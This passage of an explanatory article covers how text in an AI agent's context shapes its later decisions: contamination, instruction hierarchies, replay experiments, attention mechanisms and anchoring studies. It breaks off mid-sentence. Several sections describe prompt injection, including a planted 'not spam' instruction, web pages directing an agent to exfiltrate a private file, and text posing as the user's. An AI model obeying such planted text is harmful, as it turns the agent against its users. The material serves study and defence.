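# How What a Deployed AI Model Reads Influences Its Later Decisions

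## What a deployed model reads, and when its influence counts as contamination

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, and training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. When people put the model to work, the weights ordinarily stay as they are. Whatever the model needs for a particular task, such as who is asking, what they want and what has happened so far, has to reach it as text. All the text that a model receives for one prediction is its context, and the most it can take in at once is its context window. (Many models also accept images and sound, and the same point holds for those.)

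People now often use models for more than answering single questions. An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop. The model picks an action, such as opening a web page or editing a file, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks the next action.

Suppose a company asks an agent for a memo on whether to start selling garden robots. At step 3, the agent opens a trade website that puts the market at $4.8 billion a year. The true figure is $480 million, but someone at the website misplaced a decimal point. The agent reads other pages, builds a spreadsheet, and at step 20 recommends a budget that would make sense only in a market ten times the real size. The recommendation depends on the wrong figure, which stayed in the agent's context the whole time, while the model's weights did not change.

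The case is invented, but people who build agents describe similar ones. Vishnyakova (2026), in *Context Engineering*, uses the term "cross-step context contamination" and gives the example of an agent that carries a long reply from a banking system into all its later steps, even those where it is irrelevant. She draws on her own experience of building such systems and offers no measurements. Contamination can also be deliberate. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses attacks in which hostile text enters the context through an early read, stays there, and changes an action only several steps later.

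### Where the text comes from

An agent's context usually mixes text from several sources:

- the system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the company that runs the product, and which the user may never see
- the user's own messages
- documents that the user attaches or that a search system retrieves
- tool output, such as web pages, database records and error messages
- the model's own earlier turns
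- memory, meaning notes from earlier sessions, and summaries that stand in for a history too long to keep
- messages from other agents.

Neither the user nor the developer can always tell what text the model receives. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, mentions that OpenAI may insert system messages that the developer of an application does not know about. ChatGPT cuts part of the history in long conversations, and the user may not know which parts the model still receives. Developers can also send the model messages labeled "assistant" that it never generated.

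### One turn of the loop

The model performs no actions itself. As Vishnyakova explains, it writes a description of the call it would make (this function, with these parameters), and a surrounding program, the orchestrator, does the rest. Step 3 of the garden-robot task runs like this:

1. The orchestrator joins the system prompt, the list of available tools, the company's request and the results of steps 1 and 2 into one long sequence of text, and sends it to the model.
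2. The model generates a request to open the trade website.
3. The orchestrator fetches the page and appends both the request and the text of the page to the context.
4. The orchestrator sends the longer context back to the model, which now chooses step 4 with the $4.8 billion in front of it.

The cycle repeats until the model generates a message that marks the end of its turn.

Zhang and colleagues write the loop as three functions. Let c be the context, o the state of the outside world (an inbox, a file system), and a the action. Then

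a = T_LLM(c), new c = T_int(a, c), new o = T_ext(a, o).

The first function is the model. The second adds what the tools return to the context, c, and the third applies the action's effects to the world. The model's next decision depends only on c, so the outside world affects that decision only through the text the tools return. An error that enters c at step 3 is part of the input to every later decision unless something removes it.

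Removing the error is hard because the agent copies it. If the agent enters the figure in its spreadsheet at step 9 and reopens the file at step 14, the context at step 15 contains the figure at least three times: in the web page, in the agent's own turn and in the file. Deleting the web page would leave the other two copies.

### Whose instructions prevail

The orchestrator divides the text into messages and gives each one a role. OpenAI uses five roles: system (from OpenAI), developer (from whoever built the application), user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. The application, not the model, assigns these roles.

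Roles matter because instructions can conflict. For example, a developer's message may forbid discounts while a user's message demands one. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues proposed that a model should defer to the more privileged instruction whenever two conflict. They compared this to an operating system, which keeps ordinary programs away from its most privileged functions. Language models at the time treated every instruction as fully privileged, whoever had written it.

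OpenAI's current ranking comes from that idea. "Root" rules, which no message can override, rank highest. System, developer and user instructions follow in that order, and then guidelines, which context alone can override. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority by default. The version that sets out this order dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, the last on 18 August 2026, and mention no change to the ranking. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a counterpart, which covers how Claude should serve different "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users.

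Such a ranking is limited because it is a target for training, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the document. It also depends on the model having learned to treat tool messages differently from system messages, because software combines all the messages into a single sequence of tokens before the model processes them.

The ranking is also coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the usual scheme gives equal privilege to all instructions in messages of the same type. Instructions in a reply from the company's database therefore get the same privilege as instructions on a page by an anonymous author, because both arrive as tool output.

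The third limit matters most for the garden-robot memo, because the hierarchy ranks instructions and the $4.8 billion figure is not an instruction. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should treat any commands in tool output as information. A model that followed this rule perfectly would still take the figure as information and get the budget wrong.

### Measuring influence

That the page preceded the recommendation does not show that it caused it. The agent might have proposed the same budget anyway. To find out, an experimenter has to change the text and see whether the decision changes. The influence of a piece of text on an action is

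p(action | question, context) − p(action | question, altered context),

where p is the probability that the model takes the action, and the two contexts differ only in the text under test. Say the agent proposes the large budget in 16 of 20 attempts with the wrong figure in the context, and in 3 of 20 with the correct one. The influence of the error is then about 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. (These numbers are made up too.) A survey, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), gives the same subtraction for whole tasks: the score of the run as it happened, minus the score after someone deletes or neutralises one event and runs the rest again.

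Having a person or another model read the finished transcript and identify the step that caused the failure would take far fewer resources. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best such judge picked the right step about 14% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a completed transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it, an objection that would apply to better judges too.

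A language model samples its output at random from a distribution, so the same context can lead to different actions. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero does not fully remove the variation. According to Shah, hosted models still vary because rounding errors depend on the order of the arithmetic, which depends on how many requests the server handles together. If an agent proposes the large budget half the time regardless of what it has read, one run with the page and one without it will disagree half the time, and a careless experimenter would attribute the difference to the page. Only comparing rates over many runs can rule this out. Small samples give coarse rates. With five runs per condition, for example, each rate can change only in steps of 20 percentage points.

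**Neutral text of equal length.** Deleting a web page removes its claims, but it also shortens the context and moves everything after the page closer to the beginning. If the model's decision changes, any of these could be the reason. Experimenters can control for length and position by replacing the page with neutral filler of the same length, much like a placebo in a drug trial. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a related control from work by Liu and colleagues, who had models play 80 rounds of a game in which each player gains by cheating and both lose if both cheat. With the real history in the context, one model cooperated 6.9% of the time. When the experimenters kept two of the real rounds and replaced the other 78 with synthetic records of cooperation, it cooperated 97.4% of the time. The history was the same length in both cases, so length cannot explain the change. Weaker models' cooperation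 rates changed less.

The role label on a text can influence a model even when the words stay the same. Chen and colleagues, whose work Pakhomov and Nijkamp also report, moved wrong claims in mathematical and logical reasoning from the model's own thought into a user, tool or memory message. Models then explicitly corrected the claims more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

**When to make the change.** An experimenter who corrects the figure at step 20, and leaves the rest of the history alone, measures the page's direct effect on that one decision. This effect may be close to zero if the agent has already copied the number into its spreadsheet, even though the error came from the page. To measure the page's total effect, the experimenter has to fork the run at step 3, before the agent reads it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that if the agent has already acted on the world, correcting the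 history can put it in a situation that could never have arisen. For example, if the agent has emailed the wrong figure to a supplier, the corrected history no longer matches the inbox.

Forking early also has a drawback. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) warns that a full rerun may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test, and it compares only the one decision, with everything before it fixed. Shah similarly notes that resampling an early, irrelevant decision also resamples every later one, including the one that mattered, so the irrelevant decision seems to have an effect. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which replaces an action instead of a text, deals with this by using a matched control. It runs the agent from the same restored point five times after the replacement and five times after the agent's own original action. Both sets of runs resample the later decisions, so any difference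 between them beyond chance comes from the replacement.

All of this assumes that the experimenter has restored the same point, and agreement among the restored copies doesn't prove it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed script in place of a model. They saved the state of a test environment at 24 points and restored each one five times. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position of the random-number generator, and the differences disappeared once the researchers saved it too.

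### When influence is contamination

A large influence is usually good. Someone who asks a model about a contract wants the answer to depend on the contract, and a model that ignored its context would be useless. The subtraction above shows how much a text changed a decision. Whether the text should have changed it depends on the text's relevance, reliability and authority. Influence is contamination when the text falls short on at least one of them.

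When text has no bearing on a question but still influences the model's answer, that influence is contamination. For example, an agent might read an email containing the order number 48,200 just before it has to estimate the resale price of a van. If its estimate would have been lower had the order number been 11,300, the number has contaminated the estimate.

The $4.8 billion figure fails on reliability. The page is on the right subject and the agent had good reason to open it, but the figure is false. An outdated figure would fail in the same way. "Contamination" here describes the effect on the decision, without settling who should have caught the error. The model may still have reasoned well, since a careful human analyst might also have believed the website.

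Authority fails when text directs the model without the right to do so. OpenAI gives the example of a model deciding whether a website comment is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency, then tells any language model reading it that it is definitely not spam. This is a small prompt injection, meaning text that someone plants in material a model will read in order to turn the model against the people it works for. The comment is relevant because the model has to judge it, and the advertisement should push the answer towards "spam". But the model must not treat the claim that the comment isn't spam as an order. The same comment can therefore influence the decision properly and also contaminate it, and a test that deletes the whole comment would mix the two effects together.

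Instructions in project files are a borderline case. Programmers often keep a file named README or AGENTS.md alongside their code that gives directions to anyone working on it, such as which tests to run. An agent reads these files through a tool, and tool output has no authority by default. But a user who asks for a new feature almost certainly wants the agent to follow the project's conventions. OpenAI expects the model to act on such files, reasoning that the user has implicitly delegated authority to them. It considers an AGENTS.md in the current directory more trustworthy than a text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page not trustworthy at all.

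Nobody has written the delegation down, though, so the model has to guess its limits from what the user would approve. A direction to run the tests before saving is plainly within those limits. A direction to send the error logs to an outside server might be the team's normal practice or a line that a stranger added last week, and the wording could be identical in both cases. OpenAI's guidance is that the model should ask first when an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects.

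## How text in the context changes what the model computes

The model converts every token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, whether the token belongs to an instruction in a project file or a wrong figure on a web page. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every position. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for each possible next token, so an earlier passage can influence that token only by changing this vector.

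Attention is the step that moves information from one position to another. In transformers, the design behind most current language models, it works like this:

1. From the vector at each position, the layer computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the query at the current position, t, with the key at every position i up to t. A closer match gives a higher score.
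3. It converts the scores into weights w(t, i), which are positive and add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds the total to the vector at position t.

Leaving out some details,

new vector at t = old vector at t + Σ w(t, i) · value(i).

Suppose the garden-robot agent has just written "The market is worth $" at step 20. If the tokens of "4.8 billion" on the trade website together get a weight of 0.6, most of what attention adds comes from the wrong figure. The website may be 50,000 tokens back, but attention can bring in its information in a single operation. The weights depend on how well queries match keys, and the formula has no term for whether a passage is true or who wrote it. A model can learn in training to give less weight to text that seems unreliable, but this isn't guaranteed.

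Each layer runs many of these attention heads in parallel, then passes the vector at each position separately through an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Because earlier layers have already mixed information between positions, a later layer can also pick up the wrong figure indirectly, from the vector of a word that follows it.

### Copying from the context

Copying is one use of attention that researchers understand fairly well. Elhage and colleagues introduced the idea of induction heads in 2021, and Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads appear abruptly early in training, a history that *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) sets out. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred. Take a context that contains "Halvorsen Tools" and, much later, "Halvorsen" again. Two heads in different layers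 work together:

1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" adds to each position some information about the token before it. The vector for "Tools" now records that "Halvorsen" preceded it.
2. In a later layer, at the second "Halvorsen", the induction head's query matches positions that follow a "Halvorsen". The head puts most of its weight on "Tools" and raises the probability that "Tools" comes next.

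*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) identifies the weights that implement induction heads in a two-layer transformer and finds that their structure is fairly simple. The mechanism is more complex in larger models, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Induction heads copy false text as readily as true text. Anchoring (the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate) and self-conditioning (a model's tendency to err more after its own errors) must also depend on attention, since no other part of a transformer moves information between positions.

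Some tasks and models depend on induction heads more than others. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studied models that learned to predict an artificial sequence from the context alone. With the output of every induction head set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

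Other findings suggest that induction heads matter less. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that, in eight small models, removing the MLP block in the same layer as the strongest induction head hurt copying about as much as removing the head itself, or more. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads in 12 models with function vector heads, which compute a representation of the task that a set of examples demonstrates. Learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models, although many of them had started out as induction heads during training. Models in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) learned to copy even when their training penalised the usual induction pattern, by reading the information from positions one step away. Disabling induction heads would therefore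 probably not stop a deployed model from repeating what it has read.

### Evidence for a task, a speaker or a state of the world

A capable model that reads "hot, cold; tall, short; wet" will usually write "dry" next, though that word appears nowhere in the context. The examples have changed which task the model performs. Text can also change which speaker the model writes as, or which facts it takes for granted. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examined directions in models' internal vectors that separate factual statements from non-factual ones. Within a few turns of a conversation, a statement could move from the non-factual side to the factual side, or the reverse. The paper suggests that this happens because the conversation cues the model to play a role. The direction may then track what is true for the character, which can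 differ from what the model would answer in a fresh conversation.

The Bayesian account describes all these shifts as inference about where the text comes from. Let c stand for a possible source of the context x: a task, a kind of speaker, or a state of the world. The model's next output y then follows

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) · p(c | x),

where the sum runs over the possible sources. For two candidates, c and c′, Bayes' rule gives

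p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)].

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the text is under c than under c′. In 2022 Xie and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, an ideal predictor trained on text from a mixture of simple statistical processes would learn from context in this way. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that this result does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

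Say a model's training puts the odds against a $4.8 billion garden-robot market at 99 to 1. The agent then reads vendors' pages that give the larger figure. Vendors exaggerate, so each page is only twice as likely to give that figure if it is true as if it is false. Each independent page therefore doubles the odds:

| Pages read | Odds if the pages are independent | Probability if independent | Probability if all copy the first page |
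|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2 : 99 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 16 : 99 | 14% | 2% |
| 7 | 128 : 99 | 56% | 2% |
| 10 | 1,024 : 99 | 91% | 2% |

Seven weak cues are enough to overturn a strong prior, and the model should revise its answer if the vendors arrived at the figure independently. The last column shows the case where they all copied one page. The copies would exist whether or not the figure was true, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. A model that doubled the odds ten times instead of once would overstate them by a factor of 512. The agent's own copies of the figure, in its notes or spreadsheet, also add no evidence.

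Although counting copies is a mistake when judging the market, the repetitions are good evidence for predicting text, because a document that has given a figure ten times will very likely give it again, true or not. Language models begin their training on text prediction, which may be part of why repetition influences them so easily.

Repeating a claim in the context can sway a model more than attributing the claim to a second source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, company or event, so the models could not rely on stored knowledge. The models generally preferred a government agency's table to a social media user's. When the researchers printed the user's table twice under the same username, every model switched to the user's version, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. When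 they instead printed the table once and attributed it to two users, the average shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made the effect of repetition larger.

People rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Griffin and colleagues reported the effect in an OpenAI model in 2023, but *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) finds that the effects of repetition depend on the model.

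### How well the Bayesian formula fits

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether evidence accumulates in real models as the account predicts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions like a psychopath, say, or a moral nihilist. They then measured the probability that the model's next answer would fit the same persona. In some runs they also used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards a concept. Their formula for the odds, o, that the model adopts persona c is

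log o(c | x) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the log of the prior odds, m is the strength of the steering, and a measures how strongly the model responds to it. N is the number of examples, and γ is the weight of the evidence they carry. The exponent α makes each further example count for less than the one before. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so in this formula steering changes the prior and examples add evidence to it.

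With invented values of b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, and no steering, the model has about a 5% chance of answering in persona after 4 examples, 50% after 16 and 95% after 36. The persona barely shows at first and then takes over quickly. The crossover comes at

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)),

which is 16 here. Steering that added 3 to the log odds would bring it down to 4.

At steering strengths the researchers had held back from the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at r = 0.98, averaged over five personas. For the crossover points the correlation was 0.97. The fit is very close, but it is to averages over many prompts, for concepts with only two possible values, in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. An S-shaped curve with four adjustable numbers would fit many gradual switches, so the prediction of crossover points under steering is stronger evidence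 for the formula than the fit of the curve. The formula also departs from strict Bayesian updating by including the exponent α, which would be 0 for independent examples. The researchers added this discount because earlier work had found that evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples.

Other tests have looked for violations of Bayes' rule directly. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) checked for the martingale property: if a Bayesian forecaster gives a coin a 70% chance of heads and then imagines further tosses drawn from its own forecasts, its later forecasts should still average 70%. The models' forecasts drifted over longer sequences.

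Bayes' rule also implies that the order of the evidence should not matter. In the simulated trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, and deviations of this kind persisted when the researchers told the models to follow Bayes' rule. Zhang, Yang and Wang found in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) that models update roughly as a Bayesian would but discount older observations by a constant factor at each step. With a factor of 0.9, an observation would keep about 12% of its original weight after 20 more observations. Some discounting was sensible in their tests because the quantities the models had to track changed over time.

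*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models updated their beliefs more coherently. In *BayesBench*, Jiang and Efroni (2026) tested seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger models were also better at inferring a hidden quantity, but this improvement did not reliably carry over to predicting outcomes from that quantity.

Letting the model reason first makes a bigger difference. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule, while recent reasoning models computed the exact posterior when a formula for it existed. When they could run code, the reasoning models also came close in cases without a formula. These models can evidently do the calculation when the problem is presented as a probability problem. An agent collecting figures for a memo isn't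 given the problem in that form, and may never check whether the ten pages it read share a source.

### How models represent who wrote a passage

Attackers could once type a command into a web form and have the database run it, a problem much like prompt injection. Programmers solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because inside the model there is only text and a next token to predict.

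Role labels are tokens in the sequence. The model processes labels, instructions and data with the same weights, and any later position can attend to all of them. In a standard model, the word "delete" starts from the same vector whether it comes from the user or from a web page. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes giving a token a different starting vector when it belongs to data. Otherwise the model has to learn to distinguish instructions from data through training, as with the instruction hierarchy.

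In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured what models have learned about roles. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags for five roles (system, user, the model's private reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from a model's internal vectors. Because the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only how the tags changed the vectors. They then ran it on text whose style didn't match its tags.

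The classifier's scores depended more on the style of the text than on its tags. In a conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning averaged 85% for "reasoning" under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers wrapped everything in user tags. Across 200 real conversations and four models, text in a user's style scored 76–88% for "user" inside tool tags, and never more than 20% for "tool".

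Tokens further from the start also registered less as system text, even when more system tags were inserted. Text could register as user text simply by claiming to come from the user. Of 212 ways of introducing a command on a web page, 24% made this claim, and they made up all of the top 5% by "user" score. The scores also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 trials in which a web page told an agent to send out a private file, the agent did so 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest-scoring group.

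These results are hard to reconcile with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that models corrected a wrong claim far more often when its role label was changed. Ye and colleagues measured internal vectors, while Chen and colleagues measured explicit corrections, so a role label may affect what a model does even where the classifier's output depends mostly on style. Ye and colleagues also probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate roles better.

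### When a passage contradicts what the model already knows

Even when a model recognises that it is reading a web page, it still has to answer when the page contradicts its training. In 2023, Yu and colleagues studied this with prompts that falsely state, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for Poland's capital. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters.

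A model's confidence in its stored answer affects whether it follows a false passage. Larger models gave the memorised capital more often, and many models did so more often for countries that people write about a lot. This second effect vanished in two of the larger Qwen3 models, perhaps because they had trained on enough text to know the rarer countries well too. On questions about who wrote a book, some small models followed the false passage because they could not give the right answer even without it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) divides confidence into how often a fact appeared in training and how consistently the sources agreed on it. The name of a prime minister may appear very often but inconsistently, because it changes.

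Repetition had a strong effect here too. Stating the falsehood twice instead of once raised the share of answers that followed it to 85–97% in every model of the Pythia family. The effect of position differed between models. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model followed a false statement 41% of the time when it came immediately before the question, and 93% of the time when a paragraph about plant cells came in between, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the model simply copied whatever it read last. In many models outside that family, the unrelated paragraph made the false statement less effective, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

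The wording of the question can outweigh all of this. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital under the question-and-answer format, but did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the same words for another country. A single "context reliance" score for a model would therefore mean little. Early work identified some attention heads that promote the stored answer and others that promote the context, but Li and colleagues found in 2025 that heads can switch from one role to the other when the conflict changes slightly.

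Whether a model should rely on the text in its context or on its stored knowledge depends on the task. Someone who asks what a document claims wants the document's answer, even if it is wrong, but the model's stored knowledge can interfere. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on such tasks when the passage implausibly contradicted its knowledge than when there was no conflict.

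The apparent source of a claim also affects whether models, including recent commercial ones, accept it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it was only the user's belief. They followed a source more often when the prompt gave a higher accuracy for it. But a user's report that the tool had returned the answer swayed most models nearly as much as the tool's actual output.

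Opus 5 resisted these claims much better than Sonnet 5, but largely because it changed its answers less in general. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted 21% of those from users and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. For sources that the prompt described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. In open models, Shapira and colleagues also zeroed a tiny group of weights that support deference to the user. The models then deferred less and accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, which suggests that the two behaviours share some weights.

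## Irrelevant numbers and distracting text

In the tests of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, the added text made a claim about the question. Text unrelated to the question can also change a model's answer. The simplest case is an irrelevant number, such as an order number that an agent reads before estimating a van's resale price.

### Measuring the pull of a number

Irrelevant numbers influence people's estimates too. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed participants a roulette wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) uses these medians as a benchmark for language models.

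The number that people see first is the anchor. Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed a measure of its pull in 1995, the anchoring index:

index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

Suppose one group sees an anchor of 100 and gives a median estimate of 250, while another sees an anchor of 500 and gives a median estimate of 350. The index is (350 − 250) / (500 − 100) = 0.25, so each extra unit in the anchor added a quarter of a unit to the median estimate. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchor did. A negative index means the higher anchor led to a lower estimate. For the roulette wheel, the index is 20/55, or about 0.36.

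The index depends on how far apart the anchors are as well as how far they move the estimates. If the second group had seen 5,000 and given a median of 450, the anchors would have moved the estimates twice as far, but the index would be only 200/4,900, or about 0.04. The index also doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0.

### Known facts and invented quantities

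Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, measured anchoring in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Some of the questions were about general knowledge. Others had the same structure but asked about invented commodities, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. Bose computed an index for each item and took the median:

- on known facts, the median index was 0.000
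- on invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less returned the anchor
- the benchmark for people is about 0.49.

A median of exactly zero means the typical item did not move, though a minority could have. The invented quantities had exceptions too, since on 3 to 4% of them the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger.

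Language models are trained on text about anchoring, so a model might recognise the experiment and imitate the published result. Bose tested for this by naming the experiment in half of the prompts, which barely changed the index. Naming the experiment had a much larger effect on the same model in a test of conformity, where other participants unanimously gave a wrong answer about the length of a line. The model never went along with them when the prompt was neutral, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. Its anchoring therefore doesn't seem to be an imitation of the published result.

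It may not be a bias either. Bose points out that the anchor was the only information the model had about an invented quantity, and using it may have been rational. Whether it was depends on where the number came from. If someone asks whether a tonne of some unknown ore costs more or less than $400, they probably chose $400 because it is a plausible price, and a sensible guess would be near it. If a roulette wheel produced the number, it is equally likely whatever the ore costs, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the estimate.

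Bose has not yet tested questions that the model can answer only roughly, which would help to separate bias from sensible use of evidence. People anchor substantially on such questions, and agents often face them. A model can estimate roughly what vans cost, but not what this one will sell for, so neither 0.000 nor 1.01 is a good guide to how much the order number would shift its estimate.

Owusu and Feldman provide some evidence on partial knowledge by studying how anchoring varies with a model's confidence. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) summarises their finding that models can resist an anchor when they are confident and wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. Resistance thus depends on how strongly a model favours its answer, whether or not the answer is right. This fits Bose's two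 extremes and resembles the finding that models follow a false passage less often when they are sure of the capital it contradicts. A weak prior moves further on the same evidence, but an irrelevant number isn't evidence, so low confidence explains the size of the error without justifying it.

### How much depends on the experimenter

Bose's figures come from one model at one temperature. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much such choices can matter. She combined

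- nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama)
- three system prompts: one with a human-like persona, one with an incentive and one with neither
- three distances between anchors
- three ways of delivering the anchor
- five questions
- two rules for outliers, which either kept them or dropped them.

That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions of the experiment, all defensible. The index ranged from below zero to above 1.0, compared with a typical human range of 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher who reported only some of these versions could conclude that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor, or that they move away from the anchor. The researcher could also pick one model from each family and claim that the result held across all three families.

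The 2,430 versions come from 1,215 experiments, each analysed under two outlier rules. Some of the spread probably reflects real differences between models and questions, as Bose's results suggest. Vaccaro takes no position on whether models anchor. She uses the exercise to illustrate her argument that researchers should publish their prompts, models and analysis plans before they collect data, because another run costs only pennies and nobody sees the runs a researcher leaves out.

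A study by Pagliaro, which Bose describes, supports one half of Bose's result. It tested eleven biases in eight models and also found only weak anchoring on factual quantities. For most of the biases, prompt wording created more uncertainty than random variation between runs did.

### Tracing the number through the prompt and the model

An index shows that a number changed the answer, but not how. Valencia-Clavijo looked for the cause in the prompt, using six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. For each prompt, he scored every possible answer from 0% to 100% and computed the model's expected answer, which was usually higher when the anchor was higher. When the anchor rose by 55 points, the median shift across the six models was about 7 points, an index of roughly 0.13. The same rise produced a 20-point shift in the 1974 experiment, though the people in it answered only one question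 and the models answered several.

He then divided each prompt into four fields: the scene (such as a spinner stopping), the number, the comparison ("higher or lower than") and the request for an estimate. To measure what the number contributed to an answer y, he compared the probability of y with and without the number, for each of the eight possible combinations S of the other three fields, and averaged:

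β(y) = 1/8 · Σ [log p(y | S with the number) − log p(y | S without it)].

The anchor field's contribution is a Banzhaf value, a measure from the study of voting power. It often didn't rise when the anchor was higher, though we might expect it to if the field were what moved the estimates. In GPT-Neo-125M, higher anchors usually raised the estimate while the field's contribution fell.

The likely reason is that he averaged β over all 101 answers. If an anchor raises the log probabilities of the high answers and lowers those of the low answers by the same amount, that average stays the same even though the estimate has moved. The score therefore doesn't measure anchoring, and it isn't evidence that the number had little influence.

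Owusu and colleagues examined the model's internals instead. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options each, including the true value, a low anchor and a high anchor. In one example, the true value was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. An irrelevant sentence about a slot machine introduced the anchor. The control prompt used the same sentence but replaced the number with a string of Xs of equal length.

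They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. For each prompt they computed

m = logit(correct option) − logit(anchor option),

where a logit is the score that a model gives an option before converting scores to probabilities. m is the log of the odds between the two options, and it falls when the anchor becomes more competitive. It fell on average in all four models. In the instruction-trained Qwen model, a high anchor lowered it by 7.1, which divides the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 1,200. Even so, the model's expected answer moved by only about 20% of the range of the options, and in the instruction-trained Llama model by about 2%. A model can therefore lose much of its lead for the correct answer and still choose it.

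To find out which parts of the model carry the effect, they used activation patching, which replaces internal values from one run with values from another:

1. They ran the model on the anchored prompt and on its control.
2. For each connection between two components, they estimated how much swapping its values between the runs would change m, and ranked the connections by this estimate.
3. They ran the control prompt again and kept its own values only in the top-ranked connections. Everywhere else they inserted the values from the anchored run.

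If the selected connections carry the whole effect, the model in step 3 should behave as if it had never read the number. The measure of success is

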